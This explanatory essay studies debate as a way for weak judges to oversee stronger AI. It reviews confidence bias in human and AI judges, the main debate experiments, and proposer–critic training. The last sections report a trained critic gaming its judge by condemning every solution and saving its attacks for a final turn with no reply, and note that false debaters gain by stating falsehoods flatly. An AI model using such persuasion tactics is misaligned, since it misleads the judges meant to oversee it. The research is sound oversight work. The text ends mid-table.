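A speaker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is calibrated without knowing how any toss will land. A truth-bound debater states its actual confidence, so it is calibrated as long as it judges its own reliability well.

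### The price of saying 70%

In the bakery owner's formula, let the style feature be stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let β be the weight she gives it. If the true side states a confidence of c and the false side claims to be certain, the margin is

z = d − β(1 − c).

At 70% confidence, the true side takes a penalty of 0.3β. If the substance margin d is again 0.8, then with β = 2 the penalty is 0.6 and the true side's chance of winning falls from 69% to 55%. With β = 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the chance falls to 40%. The false side becomes the favorite once β exceeds d/(1 − c), which is about 2.7 here.

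The owner only has to decide which answer is more likely, so the honest speaker's 70% would be enough to win if the owner believed it and ignored the opponent's certainty. The honest speaker is penalized because the owner compares their stated confidence levels as if both were honest.

Hard questions hurt the true side twice, because its honest confidence is lower and the evidence is usually weaker too. To combine the two effects, suppose the judge weighs the evidence as well as the honest debater does, so that without any taste for confidence she would pick the true answer with probability c. Then d = ln(c/(1 − c)), and a judge with β = 3 gives these results:

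| Honest confidence | Substance margin | Penalty | True side wins | β above which the false side is the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.03 | 99% | 460 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.30 | 87% | 22 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 69% | 6.9 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 49% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.20 | 31% | 1.0 |

The penalty depends on the debater's uncertainty, not the judge's, so it vanishes when the honest debater is certain, even if the question is far beyond the judge. Khan and colleagues, for example, let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, so a truth-bound debater would often have been nearly certain. The penalty is severe on questions that even a strong AI system cannot settle, where people have few other ways to check the system's answers.

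### Confident errors and human raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how well people spot mistakes. They told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

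Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). The correlation alone doesn't show that people reward an assertive tone, because better answers might also sound more confident. The error counts are stronger evidence, although they depend on the researchers' own checks. The language models are long out of date, but the weakness was in the human raters.

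A more recent result hints that presentation might help falsehoods more than truths. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a check in which people made 2,400 judgments of true and false claims, worded in several ways. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). If this held in debate, β would be larger for the false side and the judge's rule would no longer be even-handed. But finding a significant effect for false claims and not for true ones doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Also, among people familiar with the topic, the authoritative wording did not raise acceptance of false claims above chance.

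### How AI judges treat a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five AI judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to one answer, both or neither, without changing the content. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the correct answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged | Both hedged |
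|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% |

When both answers are hedged, the bias nearly cancels, as expected from the equal-access argument. When only one is hedged, the smallest judge is right 94% of the time if it is the wrong answer and 47% of the time if it is the correct one.

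Most of the judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones with phrases such as "very confidently", and they liked hedged statements least. A debater with a false answer therefore does best to state it flatly, as if it were common knowledge.

Hedging the correct answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only five percentage points, but these pairs were easy for it, so the small drop doesn't show that it is almost immune to hedging. On the formula's scale, the penalty for hedging was about 0.6 with GPT-4o and 1.3 with Llama 3 8B. On a harder question, with d = 0.8, a penalty of 0.6 would lower the true side's chance of winning from 69% to 55%. If we guess that "I'm not sure" means roughly 70% confidence, these penalties correspond to β between 2 and 4.5.

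In a second task, the model judges had a correct reference answer but still penalized hedges. Llama 3 8B accepted only 47.8% of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge, compared with 95.0% when they didn't. Human judges with the same kind of reference were correct about 87% of the time regardless of phrasing. But because they could compare the two answers, this result is weak evidence of how hedging affects people who don't know the right answer.

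The bias persists in reward models, which score answers so that training can favor the better ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. Training with such a model would discourage hedging whether or not the answer was right.

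Other 2026 experiments show that tone matters even when a judge has better evidence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that cues of confidence shifted AI judges' verdicts between identical summaries. The judges' explanations shifted too, so reading them is a poor way to catch the bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges inspected another system's work for themselves, and a remark that stated a finding as fact moved them far more than one that only asked them to check for it. A debater that says "see whether the log mentions flat dough" may therefore gain less than one that states as fact what the log shows.

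A confident tone can also make a bad argument more effective. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a language model answered questions accompanied by a note in favor of a wrong answer. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher with an assertive note than with a tentative one when the note gave no reason, and 27 points higher when it gave a false reason. The formula predicts the larger gap in the second case, because the false reason brings the model closer to even odds, where any further push has more effect. The experiment used a single model, and no opponent replied to the note.

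For ordinary answers, it is reasonable for a judge with no other evidence to distrust a hedge. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models were wrong 64.0% of the time when they hedged without prompting and 40.2% of the time when they did not hedge. On the formula's scale this difference is about 1.0, within the range of the penalties that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B imposed, although the models and questions were different.

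That reasoning fails once debaters learn what persuades the judge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, three quarters of the wrong answers already came without a hedge, and a debater trained to win would stop hedging the rest. Only honest debaters would then still hedge, and a judge that is no longer being trained would keep treating their hedges as signs of error.

### When overclaiming is a bad strategy

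Confidence can still be useful evidence. In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic, in which people sound surer when they know more, and listeners give more weight to people who sound sure. They showed mathematically that these habits lead to the best joint decision when everyone wants the same outcome.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of people who had to agree on the right answer to earn the most money. In one experiment, they compared the sizes of simple shapes, and only one member of each pair had good evidence. The person with good evidence persuaded the other in 85% of trials, while the person with poor evidence did so in 10%. The person with good evidence also usually suggested an answer first. Pairs who used instant messaging seldom discussed their confidence explicitly, yet they did about as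 well as pairs who talked face to face.

A debater wants to win whether or not the judge ends up with the right answer, so the two do not share the same interests. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a car dealer who confidently promises that a used car will last five more years, which a sensible customer discounts. They left open whether the heuristic works at all among people who are partly competing.

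Listeners also trust a confident speaker less when they catch the speaker in a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) compared reactions to confident and unconfident witnesses. In one case, described by the British Psychological Society, two people testified about a car accident, and listeners found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, listeners found the unconfident one more credible.

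MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up in 2008 with a design closer to debate, in which people chose between two opposing witnesses. Credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched the facts, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

This protects a calibrated debater only if the judge penalizes confident errors more than hedged ones. Suppose both debaters' side claims are true 70% of the time, but only one debater presents them as certain. If the judge deducts the same amount for every error, the overclaimer keeps its advantage, which is 0.9 when β = 3. Now suppose she deducts 2 for a confident error and 0.5 for a hedged one. The overclaimer then loses an extra 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 on average for each claim she checks. Two checks cancel the advantage, and a third makes calibration the better strategy.

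Debaters therefore have to commit to smaller claims that the judge can check before her verdict, such as a temperature recorded in the log, and say how sure they are of each. She can't look up the answer to the main question, which is why she needs the debate. The opponent needs enough space to challenge the doubtful claims, and the judge needs a reliable way to check them. If she catches a debater overclaiming, she must also trust that debater less on everything she could not check. Otherwise the debater loses one small point and still benefits from sounding certain about the rest.

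Training can impose a similar penalty by formula. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence q. It gains a reward if the answer is correct and loses the square of the difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so it scores best by reporting its actual confidence.

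This method requires known answers, and a debater that also gains from sounding sure would still exaggerate. If it gains β per unit of stated confidence and loses K times the squared gap, it does best by overstating its confidence by β/(2K), as far as the scale allows. With β = 3, limiting the exaggeration to 10 percentage points requires K = 15.

Not every judge corrects for overconfidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited informants whose confidence poorly predicted their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not. Some adults discount high confidence even without seeing a mistake. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when certainty was high. With judges like these, β may turn negative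 near the top of the scale on the very questions where calibration would otherwise hurt an honest speaker most.

These judges were all human. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested seemed to react the opposite way, scoring confident errors higher than hedged ones, but nobody had shown them that the answers were wrong. An AI judge might still react as people do once an opponent exposes the error.

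### A tidy story against an untidy truth

A debater that must tell the truth can write as fluently as a liar, but its story may be less tidy. The true account of Tuesday's bread is incomplete, because the kitchen was cold and nobody knows how much that mattered. A debater that invents an account can start from its conclusion and leave out whatever doesn't fit. A judge who prefers the neater account may be rewarding the wrong thing, since every added detail is another chance for the story to be false.

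The evidence that tidiness misleads judges is indirect. In the detective debates, 242 participants explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues. Those who focused on physical evidence, rather than things like motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A motive makes a good story, but innocent suspects in detective fiction tend to have one too. However, the first group may just have been more careful readers.

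Complex language seems less dangerous than a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that complex answers received somewhat higher quality ratings, but crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors didn't change significantly with complexity. When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones.

### Arguing with and against belief

If an invented case is easier to present well, models might write better arguments for positions they reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, but those arguments also lost more often.

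Researchers first asked four language models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after rewording, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

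Next, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one supporting that model's belief and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which, and it tended to prefer the argument against the belief on relevance, clarity and supporting evidence.

Both results can be true because the quality of the arguments only partly decides a debate. GPT-5-chat judged single arguments on set criteria, whereas Haiku read whole debates and decided which position was right. Haiku also seems to have favored certain positions whichever models were arguing. In the debates where both sides spoke at the same time, it judged each question 24 times and chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average. In the formula, d starts out large when the judge already agrees with the believed position. If d is 1.5 and the other side's clearer argument is worth 0.5, the believed position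 still wins 73% of the time.

This explanation also weakens the finding about persuasion. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, they would win more often when arguing for their beliefs even if belief made no difference to how they argued. Carro and colleagues suggest that the higher quality ratings might also arise because lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate accounts, but they doubt that this carries over to AI systems in any simple way.

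Questions without a correct answer can separate belief from truth, which most debate experiments treat as the same thing, but they cannot show whether the truth wins. A debater that believes a wrong answer isn't lying, and it may argue just as sincerely as its opponent. Carro and colleagues take their result to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. At most, it shows that sincerity helps a debater, and sincerity would help a mistaken debater just as much. To find out how this affects whether the truth wins, experimenters would need questions with known answers on which some debaters are sincerely wrong.

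## What happened when both sides were optimized to persuade

If judges' tastes favor falsehood, the harm should grow as debaters get better at persuading. Experiments with assigned answers can test this. Suppose that extra skill or training adds g_T to a debater's score with the judge when it argues for the true answer, and g_F when it argues for the false one. When two equally trained copies meet, the true side's margin is

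z = d + g_T − g_F,

where d is the lead it had before. If g_F is larger than g_T, judge accuracy falls. With d = 0.8, gains of 1 for the true side and 1.5 for the false side lower accuracy from 69% to 57%. Equal gains leave it at 69%, and gains of 1.5 for the true side and 1 for the false side raise it to 79%. In all three cases the trained false side does better than before against untrained opponents, so that improvement alone is no evidence of an advantage.

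Researchers ran most of the direct tests in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now far out of date. The results mostly went against the hypothesis.

### More skilled debaters

Michael and colleagues used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters, not the judge, had read the story. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people at New York University took part, twelve of them from its debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater, but every judge was human.

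| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

If the people were the more skilled advocates, greater skill was associated with better verdicts in debate and worse ones in consultancy. The gap between 84% and 74% is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the rise from 78% to 84% is not, since the 95% margin of error on that rise is about ten points either way. The people also differed from GPT-4 in more than how well they argued, since they quoted nearly three times as much new material from the story per round.

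Judges got 24 of the 154 human debates wrong, and Michael and colleagues read those debates to find out why. In 46% of them, the true side didn't use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the true side. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% (two debates). However, debaters had only 750 characters, which left little room for style.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of questions but replaced the human debaters with language models, so they could vary persuasiveness more systematically. They built twenty debaters from four models and entered them in a tournament. Some debaters submitted the highest-rated of several drafts. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a model writes several critiques of a draft and the debater revises it using the one rated most helpful. The model that rated drafts and critiques had not seen the story,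 so selection favored whatever would convince an uninformed reader.

Each debater received one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. The ratings used chess's Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo uses the same formula as the bakery owner on a different scale, with one unit of margin equal to about 174 points.

Models earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this gap widened as their overall rating rose, so g_T was larger than g_F. When the strongest debater argued against a copy of itself, the true side won 76% of the time with a GPT-4-Turbo judge (a lead of about 200 rating points) and 88% with human judges (about 350 points). Without debate, the same kinds of judges were right 48% and 60% of the time.

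The pattern also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, so the debaters had not simply learned the quirks of one judge. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more genuine ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. The judge was told to trust only quotations that software had matched to the story. This gave the judge a preference that was easier for the true side to satisfy, unlike the bakery owner's preference for length, which was easier for the false side.

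The results were less favorable to debate when it ran beyond two rounds. The accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, dropped significantly, while GPT-4-Turbo's held up.

### Debaters trained on the verdict

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, went further than best-of-N selection by using reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2. The reward was the margin z, the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, plus a general quality score that later proved unnecessary. Each side gave one speech without seeing the other's.

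The judge learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without the speeches stayed at about 67%. Each version of the judge was scored on its pooled results with the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. More persuasive debaters did not clearly raise or lower any version's accuracy.

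Accuracy fell sharply when a stronger debater faced a weaker one, although it fell less with the most trained judge. Arguing for the true answer therefore only partly protected a debater against a more persuasive opponent. This is a problem for any debate in which one side is better at exploiting the judge, for whatever reason.

The clearest evidence from training against a frozen judge came a year later. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They had first trained the judge on human verdicts, which made its stated confidence match its accuracy better. The debater then wrote two speeches at each turn, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each one. They trained the debater to favor the speech that left the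 judge more confident in the debater's side.

The finished debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of matches, each covering both sides of a question. When the finished debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate than with two copies of the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶). This gain is small compared with the win rate, so most of what the debater learned seems to have helped it argue for either answer, with slightly more benefit when it argued for the true one.

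The debater's speeches now contained 96% more quoted words. Its new style also worked on GPT-4o, a judge it had not trained against, and win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 across training checkpoints. Arnesen and colleagues argue that a rhetorical trick such as repetition should not improve accuracy if it works equally well for true and false answers. By the same reasoning, it should not reduce accuracy either, provided it leaves enough room for evidence.

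### When there is nothing to quote

In all these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge did not have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier DeepMind study, tested whether the results extended to other tasks. In three of its nine tasks, the judge could not read the article the debaters had. In the other six, which included math, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

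Every debater had a higher rating when arguing for the correct answer, with or without a hidden article. On tasks with a hidden article, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive. The text tasks without a hidden article showed no clear trend, and accuracy hardly changed. Picking the best of four drafts appeared to raise a debater's rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. On these tasks, g_T and g_F were apparently about equal, which contradicts a growing advantage for falsehood but does not support one for truth.

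Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges in the hidden-article tasks responded more to the debaters because the debaters were their only source of information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that in earlier studies, debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested debate on questions designed to measure truthfulness, also found that debaters did not improve as their general ability rose, whereas judges did.

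The 2024 DeepMind study also includes debaters that are sincerely wrong. In its "open debate" setup, one debater argues for the answer the model itself would give, and a copy of the model argues for the other. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Judges were less accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but the opponent helped them notice the error, and they were much more accurate than when a consultant argued for its own wrong answer unopposed. The questions the model got wrong were probably also harder, so the judges' lower accuracy may not be due to the model's sincerity.

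The true side can do much worse when there are no quotations to check. In Carro and colleagues' study of prior beliefs, the false side won 42% of the human verdicts when copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. In Liu and colleagues' unaltered detective debates, the false side won about half the time.

These results are worse than the 88% that people achieved in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is unfair. The questions were different, and Khan and colleagues had trained their judges and dropped the weakest.

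Some small AI judges were less accurate after a debate than before it. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the debate made the judge's choices nearly random rather than biased toward false arguments. The experiment didn't vary how persuasive the debaters were, so it can't show whether further optimization would have made the judges even less accurate.

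### The same pressure without an opponent

Khan and colleagues found that in consultancy, unlike in debate, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With the strongest consultants, GPT-4-Turbo was right only 54% of the time and human judges 78%. Selection raised the win rate of consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than that of consultants arguing for the right one.

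A neutral bias can produce this pattern, even though it looks like an advantage for falsehood. Suppose the judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability σ(e + s), where e is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and s is the boost from style, which is the same for both.

| Boost from style | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
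| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% |

The wrong consultant gains 44 percentage points and the right one gains 30, because the right one was already closer to 100%. As s grows, the judge accepts nearly every answer, and accuracy falls toward 50%. In a debate between the same two answers, the boosts would cancel and the right side would win 73% of the time at any level of s.

Khan and colleagues' figures look much like the second row. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in those experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If it was right only 54% of the time, it must have accepted wrong answers in at least about 86% of the cases where the consultant argued for one.

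In the human data, too, falsehood may gain more than truth from a more skilled advocate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 13% of the time when the consultant was GPT-4 and 40% when it was a person. When arguing for the right answer, GPT-4 succeeded 74% of the time and people about 88%, assuming that they were assigned each answer equally often. The wrong answer therefore gained 1.5 units of margin from having a person argue for it instead of GPT-4, and the right answer gained 0.9. With fewer than a hundred sessions in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance.

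Both research teams point to the same likely cause. AI companies train their models to be honest and helpful, so a model starts out better at defending right answers than wrong ones. Its dishonest arguments therefore have more room to improve with practice. This explanation doesn't assume that the model argues unopposed, so it could also apply to debaters trained for longer.

The judge's accuracy may not be the best measure of what such training would teach. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), which calls consultancy especially weak, compares an AI's reward for telling the truth with its reward for lying. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. By this measure, the style boost in the table cuts the advantage of arguing for the right answer from 0.50 to 0.12.

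Arnesen and colleagues came closest to separating the ways an opposing speech helps. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy and averaged the results over versions of the models from different points in training.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, with either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
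| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing both cases, even though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. Combining separate judgments can correct for a judge who trusts everyone too much, because the excess trust cancels out, just as equal boosts from style do. The other two points may not come from replies either, because the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. Judges were as accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-turn debates.

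In these experiments, the false side seems to have lost mainly because its case looked worse than the true side's. This fits poorly with the usual explanation of why debate works, which is that liars lose because their opponents expose them. If a false side could invent a case that looked just as good, the judge would have to rely on refutations, which made little difference here.

### Conditions that favored the true side

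Khan and colleagues write that they relied heavily on checked quotations, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. A quotation checker would have marked the invented reading from the oven's thermostat as unverified, but the bakery owner had only the debaters' word.

The rules also limited the style features that the false side might have produced more easily. Michael and colleagues capped the length of every turn, and Khan and colleagues did the same for each speech because their judge preferred long arguments. These limits made their comparison of debate with consultancy fairer, but we can learn little from their results about what happens when a debater can write at any length, as some critics trained in 2026 could.

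The optimization was also mild. If a model uses a deceptive strategy in one speech out of 10,000, picking the best of sixteen drafts will select it only about 0.16% of the time, so the judge will almost never see it, however well it works. Reinforcement learning could make such a strategy common once it had been rewarded a few times. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debater, but they used a small model, two rounds of training and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the padding model, the true side lost just two percentage points under weak pressure, which would have been hard to detect in most of these experiments.

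Khan and colleagues noticed that models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and they chose more plausible wrong answers partly to prevent this. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Some of the true side's lead may therefore have come from honesty the models had already learned in training, rather than from debate, which is supposed to produce that honesty.

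Both sides received the same training or nearly the same instructions, and the true side could exaggerate too. No experiment matched a debater bound to the truth against one free to lie. Michael and colleagues found two wrongly judged debates in which the true side had been caught saying something false, and at least one debater deliberately lied to defend the correct answer. The experiments therefore tested whether false answers are easier to defend when both sides are equally unscrupulous. On the whole, false answers were not easier to defend, but the losing debater in the bakery debate refused to say things its opponent would say.

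The judges' position also differed, because Michael and colleagues told theirs the correct answer after every debate, so they could learn from being fooled. All these experiments used free-form debate, in which the debaters argue in ordinary prose and the judge weighs the whole exchange, rather than a format that narrows the dispute to one step the judge can check. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines free-form debate specifically.

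Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. Reading the transcripts cannot rule this out, because a researcher would have to think of the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. They recommend optimizing debaters harder, so that the false side finds such strategies if they exist. They add that this may be practical only once AI systems can debate well.

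## When the advantage belongs to the critic

Two 2026 studies used reinforcement learning to train more capable debaters in the proposer–critic form of debate. In this form, nobody assigns a debater a wrong answer to defend. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects the proposer's solution, so it argues against the solution whether the solution is right or wrong. If the critic can exploit the judge's stylistic preferences more easily than the proposer can, the judge may reject right answers even if they are no harder to defend than wrong ones.

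### How a role can work against the truth

The critic has at least two advantages whether or not it is right. It reads the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute their critic's advantage to this. The critic can also use its whole speech to persuade the judge, while the proposer has to solve the problem too.

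Suppose a judge who reads a solution and an ordinary critique accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then learns an emphatic style that this judge finds hard to resist, and the rates fall to 30% and 5%. On the scale of the bakery owner's formula, the new style lowers the margin by 2.2 for a right answer and 2.5 for a wrong one, so it works about equally well against both and, if anything, slightly better against wrong answers.

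Yet almost all of the judge's errors now fall on right answers. If 70 of every 100 answers are right, she used to reject 14 right answers and accept 12 wrong ones. She now rejects 49 right answers and accepts one or two wrong ones. Neither she nor the critic prefers falsehood, but her errors have become truth-correlated because the critic attacks every answer and most answers are right.

With a weaker proposer, the same critic would make the judge more accurate. If only 30% of answers were right, her accuracy would rise from 66% to 75.5%, because most of the answers she now rejects would be wrong. If the acceptance rates stay at 30% and 5% while training improves the proposer from 30% right to 90% right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75.5% to 36.5%. Part of a decline in a judge's accuracy during training may therefore come from the proposer's improvement.

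### Harsh critiques and better answers

A small study posted online in 2026 shows a critic learning this kind of attack. The experimenters trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, to play both proposer and critic on competition math problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In short debates, the critic spoke once, after the proposer. In long debates, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. For comparison, they also trained the model in two other ways. One used no critic and rewarded the model for the judge's approval, and the other rewarded it for correct answers.

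In the long version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by repeating that the solution was incomplete and fell short of a proof. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond.

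The proposer still improved. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's approval alone, though less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, it also began to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually. The four training methods then gave similar results, probably because this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

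The experimenters blame the rules for the harsh critiques. The critic always gained from a rejection, got no reward for honesty and spoke last. They expect the same behavior from other models and on other tasks.

The improvement in the proposer is less certain than the change in the critic. The results come from a single random seed, and the experimenters had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model had almost mastered these problems before training, which is probably why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have been learning to work within that limit.

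A Qwen proposer's progress in math may also be weak evidence that the judge taught it anything. One study found that Qwen models could learn math even from incorrect reward signals, though another disputed this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye leave math out of their experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) partly because of this disagreement.

### Why a less accurate judge can still teach

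Training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem, making those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a critic lowered every reward by the same amount, the comparison would not change, so a judge who rejects most correct solutions could still teach a model to produce them.

The acceptance rates in the earlier example show how far the two measures can diverge, again with 70% of answers right:

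| | Ordinary critic | Emphatic critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 74% | 49.5% |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 40 points | 25 points |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 93% |

The judge is now no more accurate than a coin toss, but right answers still earn 0.30 on average and wrong ones 0.05. The average across all answers is 0.225, so right answers earn more than average and wrong ones less, and the proposer gains by turning wrong answers into right ones. The judge accepts answers less often than before, but its acceptance is now better evidence that an answer is right.

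What the proposer learns therefore depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates more than on their general level. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for a common training method that divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Let J be the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. On this scale, a right answer's average advantage over a wrong one is J/σ. In a simplified model of training, the proportion p of wrong answers then changes at the rate

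dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning. As long as J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. When J is zero, training has no direction, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. In the example, J/σ falls from 0.86 to 0.60, so the emphatic critic makes learning about 30% slower at that point but doesn't change where it leads.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards at random. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Plesner and colleagues also corrupted rewards in a programming task, by reversing every test result for a group of attempts at a problem. When they reversed the results for 30% of groups, an 8-billion-parameter model ended only about 2 percentage points below the same model trained with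 correct rewards, although their margin of error allows for a larger loss. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But the example suggests that wrongful rejections also matter if the gap is what counts, because withholding rewards from right answers narrows it too.

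A critic can widen the gap instead. In the same paper, critics were free to agree with the proposer. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than without a critic and rejected about as many right ones. In the example, accepting 32% of wrong answers instead of 40% would widen the gap from 40 points to 48. But nobody trained these critics to win, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a trained critic would behave.

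### A larger test with Gemini

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder problems and found a better outcome for both the proposer and the judge. Their study, published in August 2026, used competition math problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, so any advantage the critic had came from its role rather than greater ability. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen.

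The judge model got about 66% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that score and soon passed it. Both roles could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They used the correct answers to measure results but trained on them only in a comparison run.

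| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
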